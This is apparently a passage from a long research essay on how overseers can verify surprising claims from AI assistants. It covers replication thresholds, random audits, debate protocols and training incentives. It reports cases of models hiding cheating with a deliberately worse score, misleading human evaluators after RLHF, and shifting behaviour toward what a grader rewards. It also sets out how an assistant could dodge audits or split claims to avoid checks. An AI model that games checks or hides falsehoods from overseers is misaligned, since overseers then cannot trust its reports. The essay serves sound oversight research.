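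The result also depends on how the overseer counts missed truths. Suppose the assistant makes only unlikely claims, and 1 in 1,000 is true. With the weight still at 4, *b* rises to 4,000 and the lower threshold falls to 0.00025, so the drug claim is now worth checking. This happens because the weight applies to the share of true claims lost, and each true claim is a larger share when true claims are rare. An overseer who cares about the total value of the discoveries should instead set *b* directly, based on the value lost by missing one true claim.

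### When a long shot is worth checking

Suppose each replication of the drug result costs $10,000. The overseer requires four passes in a row and stops at the first failure. Since 95% of useless drugs fail the first replication, the average cost is only about $10,500. The drug has a 1-in-1,000 chance of working and, if it works, a 41% chance of passing all four times. Leaving aside the small chance of accepting a useless drug, checking pays if the discovery is worth more than:

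$10,500 / (0.001 × 0.41) = about $26 million

A cheap drug that slows a common disease would be worth far more than that. Most surprising claims about obscure chemicals would not.

The overseer can lower this figure by starting with a cheaper check. Suppose a $100 review of hospital records passes 95% of true claims and 20% of false ones, and its errors are independent of the replications' errors. A pass has a likelihood ratio of 4.75, so three replications are enough for 95% confidence instead of four. Because fewer replications are needed and only a fifth of useless drugs reach that stage, the discovery has to be worth only about $4.6 million.

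The assistant can reduce the cost of checking much further by doing the hardest part of the work itself. Finding a proof may take an enormous search, but if running the proof checker costs $10, checking a theorem with a prior of 1 in 1,000 pays whenever a proof would be worth more than $10,000. Escalation is therefore easiest to defend when the assistant can supply evidence that is hard to produce and easy to check.

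An AI can make its evidence easier to inspect even when that evidence is not a formal proof. Zhang and colleagues describe an organizer reviewing an AI-written conference schedule that lists Lee as both a keynote speaker and a panelist. The organizer asks whether Lee can attend both, and the AI has to cite the two listings. If they show the panel starting 15 minutes before the keynote ends, the organizer can see the conflict without reading the rest of the schedule.

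One conflict is enough to reject the schedule, but accepting it takes many passed checks, drawn at random from a full list of requirements. In Zhang and colleagues' method, each pass multiplies the evidence by:

1 / (1 − c × d)

Here *d* is the chance that a correctly performed check would expose a false claim, and *c* is the chance that the person performs it correctly. If *d* is 0.2 and *c* is 0.99, each pass multiplies the odds that the claim is true by about 1.25. By my calculation from their bounds, an even-odds claim would need 14 passes to reach 95% confidence, and the drug claim would need 47.

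More checks also give a true claim more chances to fail through somebody's mistake. If the AI always answers adequately, the method guarantees that a true claim passes 14 checks at least 87% of the time, but for 47 checks the guaranteed minimum is only 62%. People also get tired, so Zhang and colleagues limit the number of rounds. A review that runs out of rounds ends in rejection, which in their protocol means only that the person hasn't accepted the claim. An overseer should record such a claim as unresolved, not false.

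### Random audits

The two-threshold policy needs a calibrated score, and an overseer often won't have one. Kiyani and colleagues designed an algorithm, Selective Strong Verification, that learns the thresholds as it goes. The overseer chooses a target for each of the two error rates, and the algorithm works as follows:

1. The cheap check scores a claim.
2. If the score falls between the two thresholds, the algorithm buys the strong check and follows its result.
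3. If the score is above the upper threshold, the algorithm usually accepts the claim. If it is below the lower threshold, the algorithm usually rejects it. In both cases there is a small chance of a random audit, in which the algorithm buys the strong check anyway and follows the result.
4. After every strong check, the algorithm adjusts its thresholds.

Suppose the overseer is willing to accept 10% of false claims unchecked, the algorithm audits one high-scoring claim in ten, and its step size is 0.01. When an audit shows that a high-scoring claim is false, the upper threshold rises by:

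0.01 × (1 − 0.1) / 0.1 = 0.09

The algorithm divides by the audit rate because each error it catches stands for about ten that it would have caught by auditing everything. When a claim between the thresholds turns out to be false, the upper threshold falls by only 0.001. These movements balance when about 10% of false claims score above the upper threshold. True claims move the lower threshold in a similar way.

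Without random audits, if nearly every claim scored above the upper threshold, the algorithm would keep accepting nearly all of them without measuring how many were false. Auditing rejected claims is just as important for surprising truths, because an overseer who never checks low-scoring claims can't discover that the scores are too low.

Kiyani and colleagues prove that both error rates stay close to their targets whatever claims arrive and however bad the weak check is, but this guarantee can take many claims to become tight. With a 10% audit rate and a step size of 0.05, their formula still allows the false-accept rate to exceed its target by about 10 percentage points after 10,000 false claims. To accept the drug claim on a weak check's score alone, the overseer would need a false-accept rate of around 1 in 32,000. Shrinking the margin to that size would take roughly 90 billion false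 claims. An overseer can therefore use the algorithm to ration strong checks, but not to certify that a weak check is good enough for very surprising claims.

The guarantee also covers only the average over all claims, as Kiyani and colleagues acknowledge. If 1% of true claims are very surprising, the algorithm could reject all of them and still miss less than 5% of true claims overall. An overseer could protect surprising truths by giving surprising claims their own thresholds and a higher audit rate. Learning those thresholds would be slow because there would be few true claims to learn from.

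In experiments, the algorithm reached its error targets much sooner than the worst case allows. In one, a language model filled in small sudoku puzzles one digit at a time, and a single wrong digit usually ruined the puzzle. Using the weaker score alone solved 33.6% of the puzzles, while checking every digit solved 44.2% with an average of 5.32 strong checks per puzzle. With both error targets at 1%, the algorithm solved 43.1% with an average of 2.87 strong checks. It therefore kept about nine-tenths of the improvement from checking every digit, with a little over half the checks.

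The savings were smaller on the hardest competition mathematics problems, where scores from the weaker checks were less decisive. The algorithm got 60% right with 2 strong checks per problem, compared with 63.5% with 2.8 when it checked everything. Neither experiment tested claims as improbable as the drug claim, but the difference between them suggests that savings shrink as the weaker checks become less informative.

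### Choosing among cheap checks

An overseer may also have several cheap checks and not know which to trust. *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints* (Hajihashemi and Shen, 2026) extends the algorithm to choose among them. The extended algorithm gives each check a weight, picks one at random in proportion to the weights, and raises the weight of those that agree with the strong check at low cost.

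One test of the algorithm used two small language models as weaker checks, counted as 10% and 20% of a strong check. On mathematics problems that ranged from easy to hard, the algorithm picked the 10% model 55% of the time for easy problems and 19% for hard ones, although it had no difficulty labels. It solved 73% of the problems using the equivalent of 0.31 strong checks per answer on average, compared with 70% and 0.34 for the better of the two models on its own. Some of this gain came from another change, since the new algorithm also counted how many of the other answers to the same problem agreed.

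With a target of 20%, the original algorithm accepted 77% of wrong answers when it used the cheaper model and 58% when it used the other. Both models scored wrong answers at about 0.83 on average, so a high score was weak evidence that an answer was right, and there were only 400 problems to learn from. The new algorithm kept the rate to 16%. An overseer should therefore test a cheap check on wrong answers before using it to save money, since a system in training may learn to produce the errors that the check misses.

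### Long reports and fixed budgets

AI systems can write claims much faster than people can check them. Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, calculate what happens when a reviewer checks a fixed number of claims, chosen at random, from longer and longer reports. If an unreliable report has *n* claims, two of them false, and the reviewer checks *b*, the chance that the reviewer misses both is:

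(n − b)(n − b − 1) / [n(n − 1)]

If an unreliable report contains two errors and an overseer checks five of its claims, the overseer will miss both errors 22% of the time when the report has 10 claims and 88% of the time when it has 80. If half of all reports are reliable, a 10-claim report that passes is 82% likely to be reliable, but an 80-claim report that passes is only 53% likely to be. When the number of checks stays the same, adding true claims to a report with errors makes it more likely to pass, so a pass is weaker evidence of reliability.

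To be 80% confident that a report is reliable, the reviewer has to check 5 claims out of 10, or 40 out of 80. For 90% confidence, the reviewer has to check 7 out of 10, or 53 out of 80. Bańka and Chudziak tested these predictions on artificial reports built from a database of labeled claims, and the results matched closely. Their experiment assumed that the reviewer never makes a mistake, so it confirms the arithmetic but doesn't show how well real reviewers would do.

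Surprising conclusions make the problem worse. Suppose the case for the drug rests on 80 claims, and two of them would be false if the drug didn't work. To get a likelihood ratio of 18,981 from random checks, the overseer would have to check 79 of the 80. If ten of the claims would be false, 48 checks would be enough. An overseer with a small budget could ask the assistant for a shorter report with only the claims the conclusion depends on.

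### What is at stake

How confident the overseer needs to be depends on what they plan to do with the claim. Bańka and Chudziak use a standard rule for this. If accepting a true claim gains *V* and accepting a false one loses *L*, acceptance is worthwhile when the probability that the claim is true is at least:

L / (V + L)

The 95% confidence used for the drug claim so far is right only if a false acceptance would cost 19 times as much as a true one would gain. Combining this rule with the earlier formula for required evidence gives:

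required likelihood ratio = (L / V) × (odds against the claim)

Suppose a successful clinical trial would be worth $1 billion and a failed one would cost $50 million. The overseer should fund the trial at any confidence above 4.8%, even if it would probably fail. The required likelihood ratio is 0.05 × 999, or about 50, so two passes of the replication are enough. Prescribing the drug to a million patients in place of an established treatment could do much more harm. If that makes *L* 19 times *V*, the overseer again needs a likelihood ratio of 18,981 and four passes.

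The same claim can therefore have enough support to justify a trial but not a prescription. It may also have too little to earn the assistant its full reward, since rewarding a false claim affects how the assistant behaves on later ones. An overseer can set a different standard for each decision. Once two passes have justified the trial, further replications are worth running only if they could change the decision to hold it.

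### Claims that no available check can settle

All of this assumes that a strong check exists, and many claims in philosophy, strategy and long-range forecasting don't have one. Suppose an AI system argues that people have badly misjudged which beings can suffer, or that a particular treaty would make war more likely in 2080. An overseer can read the argument but can't use an experiment or proof checker to find out whether the conclusion is right.

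Asking experts to judge doesn't remove the difficulty. If a developer trains a system on professional philosophers' ratings of its arguments, the system learns to write what philosophers find convincing. If the philosophers share a mistaken view, training will reward arguments for it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that people can't check the AI outputs that matter most. People want very capable systems to find plans that people could not, using facts about the world that people don't know. If people could work out all the effects of such a plan, he reasons, the system would have to be weaker than they are in that area. He concludes that people could not safely check any plan powerful enough to save the world from dangerous AI before using it.

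Recent mathematics counts against a general version of this argument. Hindustan Times reported that Lean's developers used their checker to confirm a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that, at 17 million lines, is far too long for anyone to read. People can verify some results they could never have found. However, the example helps much less with the cases that worry Yudkowsky, because a plan for the world usually lacks the exact statement that a theorem has.

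Another reply is that the overseer doesn't have to be able to check every possible plan. No program can decide, for every other program, whether it will ever finish running. But someone who only needs a program that finishes can refuse any whose behavior is unclear and ask for a simpler one. An overseer could likewise accept only plans they can follow. This would rule out some good plans, perhaps including the best ones. It also fails when the overseer wrongly believes they have understood a plan.

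### Why honesty on easy questions may not carry over

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that a system trained to be honest on questions developers can check may not be honest on the rest, even if every label in training is correct.

They give the example of a system that learns to judge computer code from an engineer's labels. The engineer is always right about simple code, so an honest system and a human simulator earn the same reward. The two give different answers only later, when the code has a flaw too subtle for the engineer to notice.

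Scott Alexander's essay described the same problem informally, and the proof adds exact conditions. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the system can learn to predict, every fully capable system will be dishonest, because honest answers would score lower. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, the system may or may not be honest.

The theorem applies to training methods that evaluate only behavior and don't favor any system over others that perform equally well. A method that inspected a system's internal workings, or somehow favored honest systems, could avoid its conclusion. The theorem also doesn't establish how likely dishonesty is. Friedl and colleagues assume that the system and its developers describe the world with the same set of variables, which makes their problem easier than the real one.

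The result limits what a track record can establish. Suppose the overseer can't tell whether the assistant is honest or has learned to say what experts would conclude. If the assistant answers 1,000 checkable questions correctly, and either kind of system would have done so, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the answers don't help the overseer tell which kind it is.

Resolved questions on which experts were originally wrong are much more informative. Suppose an honest system would get 70% of these right in advance and a system that repeats expert opinion would get 10%. Five correct answers would then have a combined likelihood ratio of 7⁵, or about 17,000. But they wouldn't rule out a system that predicts what experts will say once the outcome is known. Such a system would look honest on every question that is eventually resolved, and could still mislead people about questions that never are.

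### Arguments with hidden flaws

Debate between two AI systems can help an overseer check more claims if it narrows the dispute to a small point that a person can judge. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes how this might work for a large piece of code. The critic says that one function returns the wrong value. The code's author traces through the function, and the dispute narrows to which version of a software library is in use. A person can look that up without understanding the rest of the code.

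A dishonest debater can defeat this process with an obfuscated argument, which breaks an easy question into many difficult subclaims, at least one of them false. The opponent may know the argument contains an error but be unable to find it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that such arguments arose without prompting in earlier experiments.

In prover-estimator debate, the prover breaks the claim into subclaims, and the estimator gives each one a probability. The prover then has to pick a subclaim and say whether its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. If neither debater can find the flaw in an obfuscated argument, the estimator can give low probabilities to many of the subclaims, and the prover will be unable to show that any particular probability is too low. The obfuscated argument therefore loses on average, and the estimator doesn't need much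 more computing power than the prover.

In exchange, the method rejects some true claims. An honest prover is sure to win only if its argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of its subclaims don't change its conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected their definition of stability after finding an error in the main theorem of an earlier version of their paper.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) explains stability with a claim that is true if most of the correct papers in a field support it. Suppose the AI says two-thirds of the papers do. If the claim is false, at most half do, so at least a quarter of the papers the AI cites as support must be wrong or misdescribed. A critic who picks one cited paper at random has at least a 1-in-4 chance of catching a lie. Sixteen random picks would miss every lie only about 1% of the time,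 and 35 would give the likelihood ratio that the drug claim needs.

Suppose the AI says that 50 papers out of 99 support the claim. One false citation would overturn that majority, so the critic would have to check all 50. Under Li and colleagues' rules, the critic can instead point out that the argument is too fragile, and the AI loses the debate.

The number of attempts needed to find a flaw grows quickly when the subclaims need debates of their own. If each level gives the critic a 1-in-4 chance of choosing well, a debate with five levels finds the flaw only about once in 1,000 attempts. Running that many debates is still much better than checking billions of subclaims. Li and colleagues also prove that no method can do substantially better if it treats human judgment as a black box that only answers questions, so a substantially better method would have to use some known structure in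 how people judge.

They argue that fragile arguments deserve suspicion when each step depends on imprecise human judgment. This is reasonable, but it excludes many arguments in philosophy and strategy, which often fail if any step is wrong. If ten independent steps are each 95% likely to be right, the chance that all of them are right is only about 60%. Mathematical proofs are just as fragile, but a proof checker can make each step nearly certain. Without such a checker, an overseer should prefer conclusions that several separate lines of argument support.

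Better debate rules may also not be enough if the gap in ability keeps growing. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* cites a 2025 comparison of four kinds of oversight game. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability, but success became less likely in all four games as the system under oversight grew stronger.

### Deciding without a full check

An overseer who can't settle a claim can often test parts of it. The forecast about the treaty might imply that military spending will rise within five years and that certain border disputes will get worse. Suppose each development is twice as likely if the forecast is right as if it is wrong. If three independent developments happen, the likelihood ratio is 8, which raises an even-odds forecast to 89% but a forecast that started at 1 in 1,000 to only about 0.8%. Partial checks can therefore help decide an open question,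 but they will rarely establish something that seemed nearly impossible.

The assistant's record on resolved forecasts can also help, as long as the questions are similar. Accuracy on one-year forecasts is weak evidence of accuracy on fifty-year ones. Friedl and colleagues' result applies to both.

An overseer needs less confidence to take a reversible action, because *L* is smaller. If a city doubts an AI system's advice about its schools, it can try the advice in two schools for a year. If good advice would gain 10 times as much as a failed trial would lose, the trial is worthwhile at any confidence above 9%, and its results provide a new check on the advice. But a series of small, easily reversed steps can add up to a change that nobody can undo, so the overseer should decide in advance when to stop and what would count as failure.

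Otherwise, the overseer can leave the claim open. Kiyani and colleagues' model has no such option, so rejecting a true claim always loses the full *b*. If the overseer keeps the claim on file and can check it later with almost no effort, the only loss is from the delay. Suppose *b* is 1,000 and waiting loses a tenth of the value. An immediate check would be worthwhile at a score of 0.001 if the alternative were permanent rejection, but only at 0.01 or higher if the overseer could wait. For the drug claim, the overseer would do better to wait for new patient records than to pay for a replication now.

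An overseer who leaves a claim open may still have to make a decision that depends on it. If an AI system reports that a product already on sale is dangerous, an overseer who suspends judgment must still decide whether sales continue. The stakes rule also applies to this decision. If a pause would cost $1 million and the danger, if real, would cost $1 billion, the overseer should pause sales at any probability above about 1 in 1,000, which is far lower than the probability needed to justify believing the report.

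## How would an AI trained under this rule adapt to it?

Under the escalation rule, an overseer never deducts anything for surprise, but training will still steer the assistant toward ordinary claims if surprising truths are rewarded less often than ordinary ones. The calculations below show only what the rule would reward, and the experiments used related kinds of training.

### When a demand for evidence acts as a penalty

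The drug claim has to pass the earlier replication four times in a row. A true claim does so only 41% of the time, so a reward of 1 is worth 0.41 on average. For a true claim that needs only one pass, the same reward is worth 0.8. If the one-pass claim started at even odds, the drug claim is 9 bits more surprising, and the assistant loses about 0.04 per extra bit. That is nearly as much as the explicit surprise penalty of 0.05 per bit in the first comparison of the two rules.

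The loss grows if the assistant also loses points for each replication. Suppose it loses 0.1 points each time, perhaps because it could have spent the time on other claims. A true drug claim goes through about three replications on average before it fails one or passes all four, so its value falls to about 0.11, compared with 0.7 for the claim that needs one pass. The assistant usually won't be certain that the drug works, and it gains by submitting the drug claim only if it is at least 48% sure, while 7% is enough for the other claim. Delay can be worse than the lost points, because a claim earns nothing if the training run ends before the fourth replication does.

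A system that is rarely rewarded for surprising truths may stop producing them. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) describes a toy game in which a familiar action, using a key, usually works, but switching to a hammer is sometimes better. When the models had seen the switch in 1 of every 23 decisions before reward training began, they learned to switch when it was better in 9 of 10 runs with small groups, and training closed 83% of the gap to the best possible play. When the switch was rarer, training strengthened the models' existing habit and did worse than no reward training. If an assistant reports a surprising truth once in 1,000 tasks and 41% of those reports succeed, training will reinforce such a report in about one of every 2,400 tasks.

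### Reducing the hidden penalty

Requiring four separate passes wastes information, because a result just short of the threshold counts as a complete failure. If the overseer instead pooled the patients from all four replications and ran one test with a false-accept rate of about 1 in 22,000, a true claim would pass about 85% of the time, by the standard formula for a one-sided test. A pass would still provide the required likelihood ratio of about 19,000. The overseer should also check that the hospitals' results agree, since a fault at one hospital could distort the pooled result.

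Counting failures as evidence, described earlier, helps about as much. If the overseer allows up to seven replications, a true drug claim succeeds about 86% of the time.

The overseer can also pay for the checks, but then the assistant loses nothing by submitting bad claims. The refundable deposit described earlier would discourage that if its size suits the check. A deposit of 2 points worked for a check that true claims pass 90% of the time. With the same deposit, the assistant would lose 0.77 points on average by submitting a true drug claim that has to pass four times in a row. It would gain about 0.57 points on average if up to seven replications were allowed.

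If the overseer has to keep the four-pass rule, a larger reward can make up for true drug claims being accepted less often. A reward of 2.4 for an accepted drug claim and 1.25 for an accepted claim that needs one pass makes every true claim worth about 1 on average. False drug claims still earn almost nothing on average, because they pass four times in a row only about 6 times in a million.

### A bonus for confirmed surprise

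An overseer could go further and pay more for a claim the more surprising it was. Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, describes a payment rule that would do this. A scoring rule pays forecasters according to the probability they gave to what actually happened. In Hanson's market version, anyone can change the current probability, and their payment is the score of the new probability minus the score of the old one. With logarithmic scores:

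payment = b × ln(new probability of the actual outcome / old probability of the actual outcome)

Here b sets the size of the rewards and penalties. With b = 1, an assistant that moves the probability of the drug claim from 0.001 to 0.95 gains about 6.9 if the drug works and loses about 3.0 if it doesn't.

Exaggeration lowers the assistant's expected payment. If it is 50% sure of the drug claim, it can expect 2.8 from reporting 50% but 1.9 from reporting 95%. The bonus also costs less on average than its size suggests. Hanson shows that a sponsor who starts the market at her own beliefs expects to pay at most the entropy of those beliefs, a measure of how uncertain she is. That is 0.69 for an even-odds claim but only 0.008 for the drug claim, because she would so rarely have to pay the 6.9.

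The assistant might still spend its time on surprising facts that nobody needs. *lmsr subsidy parameter is the price of information*, an essay on these markets, suggests that the subsidy parameter b should reflect how important a question is. The overseer could then reward learning about a common disease much more than learning about an obscure chemical.

A harder problem is that Hanson's rule bases rewards on the truth, while the overseer sees only the result of a check. Suppose a single replication determines the reward, and the assistant has correctly identified a drug as useless. It can still raise the probability that the drug works from 0.1% to 5%, the chance that a useless drug passes by luck. It gains 3.9 if the drug passes and loses 0.05 otherwise, so it gains about 0.15 on average. Across 1,000 useless drugs, that adds up to about 148, while a real discovery that starts at 0.1%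 can't earn more than 6.9.

The overseer could prevent this by starting the market at the probability that the drug passes the replication, about 5.1%, instead of the probability that it works. The assistant would then gain almost nothing by betting on flukes. But a simpler bonus that awards 1 point per bit when a claim passes, and deducts nothing when it fails, would give the assistant an average of half a point for each useless drug.

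The assistant could also make its discovery look less likely beforehand. If its casual remarks lower the overseer's prior from 1% to 0.1%, it later earns an extra 2.3 points for a true claim. In Hanson's market, the assistant would have to lower the probability with a forecast, and it would lose the same 2.3 points on that forecast if the drug worked. An overseer who gives a bonus should therefore score every forecast and fix the starting probability before the assistant can influence it.

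Under the escalation rule, the assistant has the opposite incentive, to make its claim look more likely beforehand. A reward that only makes up for a surprising claim's lower chance of passing seems safer than a bonus for surprise itself, because it gives the assistant less reason to seek out surprising claims.

### Splitting a surprising claim into ordinary ones

The total payment in Hanson's market depends only on the first and last probabilities. Moving the drug claim's probability from 0.001 to 0.1 and then to 0.95 earns the same as moving it directly from 0.001 to 0.95. The escalation rule doesn't have this property unless the overseer adds it.

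Few overseers would check every remark in a long conversation. Suppose one lets through anything with no more than 1 bit of surprise. The assistant says that the drug reaches the brain, then that it binds to a certain protein there, then that the protein contributes to the disease, and so on for ten steps. Each step looks about as likely as not, given the steps before it. But the surprise of the whole chain is the sum of the surprise at each step:

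total surprise = −log₂ P(step 1) − log₂ P(step 2, given step 1) − … = 10 bits

The chance that all ten steps are true is therefore 1 in 1,024, although no single step was surprising enough for a check. The overseer goes wrong by treating each step as established and resetting the total surprise to zero. They should instead add up surprise across the conversation, and across several conversations if the assistant could spread the steps between them.

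Checking the steps helps only if each check leaves very little doubt. The table assumes independent replications, each with a likelihood ratio of 16.

| Passes for each step | Confidence in one step | Confidence in all ten | Total passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.1% | 0 |
| 1 | 94% | 55% | 10 |
| 2 | 99.6% | 96% | 20 |

Testing the conclusion directly would take much less work, since it requires four passes. The conclusion may also be more probable than the whole chain, because the drug could work in some other way. If the overseer recorded a prior for the conclusion before the conversation began, they can use that instead of the running total.

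A running total can also discourage useful detail. If a report contains 80 independent claims that are each 95% likely, their surprise adds up to about 6 bits. An assistant that has to provide evidence for all 6 bits would do better to leave most of the claims out. The overseer should count only the claims that the conclusion depends on.

### Falsehoods that nobody would question

The biggest gap in the escalation rule is that it accepts unsurprising claims without further evidence. The overseer already gives a 99.9% probability to the report that the drug does nothing, which is above the 95% required for acceptance. If the drug works, the assistant gets a reward of 1 for that false report and an average of 0.41 for the true one. As under a surprise penalty, the assistant gets more reward for a falsehood the overseer expects than for a surprising truth, unless something else exposes the falsehood.

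An AI system can also make a dishonest result less surprising to avoid attention. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites an example from Anthropic's assessment of its Claude Mythos model. The model had gained unauthorized access to the correct answers for a task, and it deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks."

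Random audits of unsurprising claims can deter such falsehoods, but only if the assistant loses enough when caught. Suppose audits always find the truth and a false report loses 10 points when caught. The overseer would have to audit about 5.4% of unsurprising reports to make the false report worth no more than the true one. If better tests had raised the true report's average reward to 0.86, auditing 1.3% would be enough, so reducing the hidden penalty also makes lying easier to deter.

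High stakes also justify checking claims that the overseer already believes. If an assistant reports that a power plant's safety system is working, the overseer might start 99% confident but want to be 99.99% confident. The overseer then needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of 101.

The assistant can adapt in these ways without planning to. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection, to language model training. The change in a trait's average level equals the covariance between the trait and how strongly training reinforces the outputs that have it. A trait can therefore spread because it is common in highly rewarded outputs, even if the reward doesn't target it.

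Suppose an assistant avoids surprising conclusions in 10% of its reports, regardless of the evidence. The overseer accepts 95% of these reports and 60% of the others. If training makes each kind of report more common in proportion to its acceptance rate, the share that avoids surprising conclusions rises to 15% after one round and 92% after ten. The overseer could watch for this by tracking how often the assistant reports something unexpected, especially on questions whose surprising answers the overseer already knows.

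### Learning to convince the evaluator

Training on human approval can also make false answers more convincing. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with two small language models. They trained one to answer questions about long passages, using reward models that imitated human judgments. They trained the other to write programs, rewarding programs that passed the two simplest tests, because people checking the programs usually wrote only a few simple tests. People then judged work that each model had produced before and after training, with 3 minutes for each answer and 10 for each program.

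Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but accuracy barely improved. On questions about a passage that the model got wrong both before and after training, people's approval of its answers rose from 41% to 65% with one reward model and from 47% to 70% with the other. The trained model had learned to select or invent supporting evidence. The programming model wrote programs that were harder to read and contained fewer of the errors people usually look for.

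If approval is the check, its false-accept rate is the rate at which people approve wrong answers. The highest possible likelihood ratio for approval, which assumes people approved every correct answer, fell from 2.4 to 1.5 with the first reward model. An overseer who measured the check's power and false-accept rate before training would therefore be relying on outdated figures. The judges worked under time pressure and the models are small by current standards, so the size of the change may not carry over, but an overseer should keep retesting a check on the assistant's latest errors.

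Later studies have found similar problems when an automatic grader replaces the person. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, a 2026 conference paper, trained models in four games with built-in loopholes, including one that let a model influence its own evaluation. The models often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to.

It is less clear how far such habits spread. *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an August 2026 experiment in which Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the worst training tasks it could find, many of which rewarded cheating. The model cheated on graded tasks but was no worse than the ordinary version on alignment tests that didn't involve grading. It misbehaved on those tests too when Anthropic told it that it would be graded and made the grader visible. These results are reassuring about ordinary conversations but much less so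 about the escalation rule, because an assistant submitting a claim for acceptance is doing a graded task.

The newest models cheat less. According to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, the safety company Gray Swan measured how often AI agents exploited flaws in 25 test scenarios. The rate was 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, and above 10% for several other companies' models. Even at 0.8%, an assistant would cheat about eight times in 1,000 similar opportunities.

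### Testing a claim before submitting it

Lee, Kim and Park (2026), in *When Can You Trust an Agent's Own Verifier?*, tested whether an AI agent would learn to game a verifier that checked its explanations. The agent designed machine-learning systems and gave reasons for its choices. If it said that a piece of data was important, for instance, the verifier removed that data, retrained the system and measured how far its accuracy fell. The agent's score was based on the average fall across its claims.

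An average like this can reward making fewer claims. If one of eight claims has no effect on accuracy, leaving it out multiplies the score by 8/7, although the system is no better. Lee and colleagues therefore expected the agent to make fewer claims as they gave the verifier more weight.

In the original setup, the verifier had too little influence to provide a real test. Its average contribution to the agent's objective was less than a tenth of the usual variation in accuracy. Lee and colleagues raised this ratio to about 42 on one task and 64 on another, but the number of claims did not fall significantly on any of the six tasks. When they explained the scoring and told the agent to make fewer claims, it cut them by 18–35% on four tasks. The agent could therefore make fewer claims but hadn't discovered that this would help.

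This null result is weak evidence about a system in training. The feedback didn't include the number of claims, and the agent made at most 38 proposals in a run. The feedback also came through the agent's prompts and didn't change the model itself. Lee and colleagues call the result "largely structural." A system in training would have many thousands of attempts, and each reward could change its later behavior.

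The signs were more worrying when the agent could query the verifier up to four times before committing to its claims. On four of the six tasks, it made fewer claims and a larger share of them passed, though only two of these changes were bigger than the variation between identical runs. On a credit-scoring task, the share that passed rose from 40% to 50%, but the explanations scored about half as well on data the verifier hadn't used. Part of that drop may come from how the score treats small systems.

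An overseer who saw only the pass rate would have thought the explanations were improving. An overseer could also keep a second check that never affects the reward. If claims pass the first check more often but do worse on the second, the assistant is probably learning to pass the first check rather than to be right.

The assistant should have access to some checks before it submits a claim, but not others. It can run a proof checker without limit and do little harm. But letting it privately repeat a replication would be a serious mistake, because it could then submit a lucky pass without mentioning the failures.

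### Learning what the grader wants

A system could also learn a more general strategy, which is to work out what its grader rewards and do that. Like the human simulator described earlier, such a system is hard to detect, because it behaves just like an honest one whenever the grader rewards honesty. Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, found a way to separate the two:

1. They made two copies of a model and trained each on invented documents. One set said that the grader rewards completing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other set reversed these preferences.
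2. They gave both copies a coding task in which the model had promised a supervisor to be honest but could finish only by breaking the promise.
3. They compared how often each copy broke it. A large difference in the grader's favor shows that the model's behavior depends on what it believes the grader rewards.

They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training. The late version broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents said the grader rewarded completing the task, and 9% when they said it rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Across 14 coding tests, the models also increasingly sided with the grader on programming style as training went on. In another model, gpt-oss-120b, training that rewarded cheating increased the average shift toward the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points.

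*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a course project, tried to replicate this effect in Olmo 3 and did not find it. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers have published versions from before and after reward training. One small replication doesn't outweigh the original result, but it suggests that the outcome depends on the model and its training.

*Physics of RL* offers a possible reason. In its toy model, more varied reward training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge, presumably because working out what the grader rewards is useful in every task, unlike a trick for one task. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, gives a way to measure which training pressures make such traits more common. Developers could use measurements like these to change the training task responsible,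 instead of only penalizing the resulting behavior.

Under the escalation rule, a system that follows its grader would have good reason to learn which claims go unchecked. Højmark and colleagues warn that more training examples may not remove this strategy. The system might tell the truth where it expects a check and an unsurprising falsehood elsewhere. Unpredictable audits would make that riskier, as would including surprising truths among the rewarded answers.

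Developers can also train for honesty directly. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models* describes an experiment in which OpenAI added a small amount of training on traits such as truthfulness and openness about reasoning to its usual reward training. The model improved on 44 of 53 tests of qualities such as honesty, sycophancy and cheating. But a model that had only learned what graders like could also improve on many of those tests, so an overseer would still need to audit the claims that seem least suspicious.
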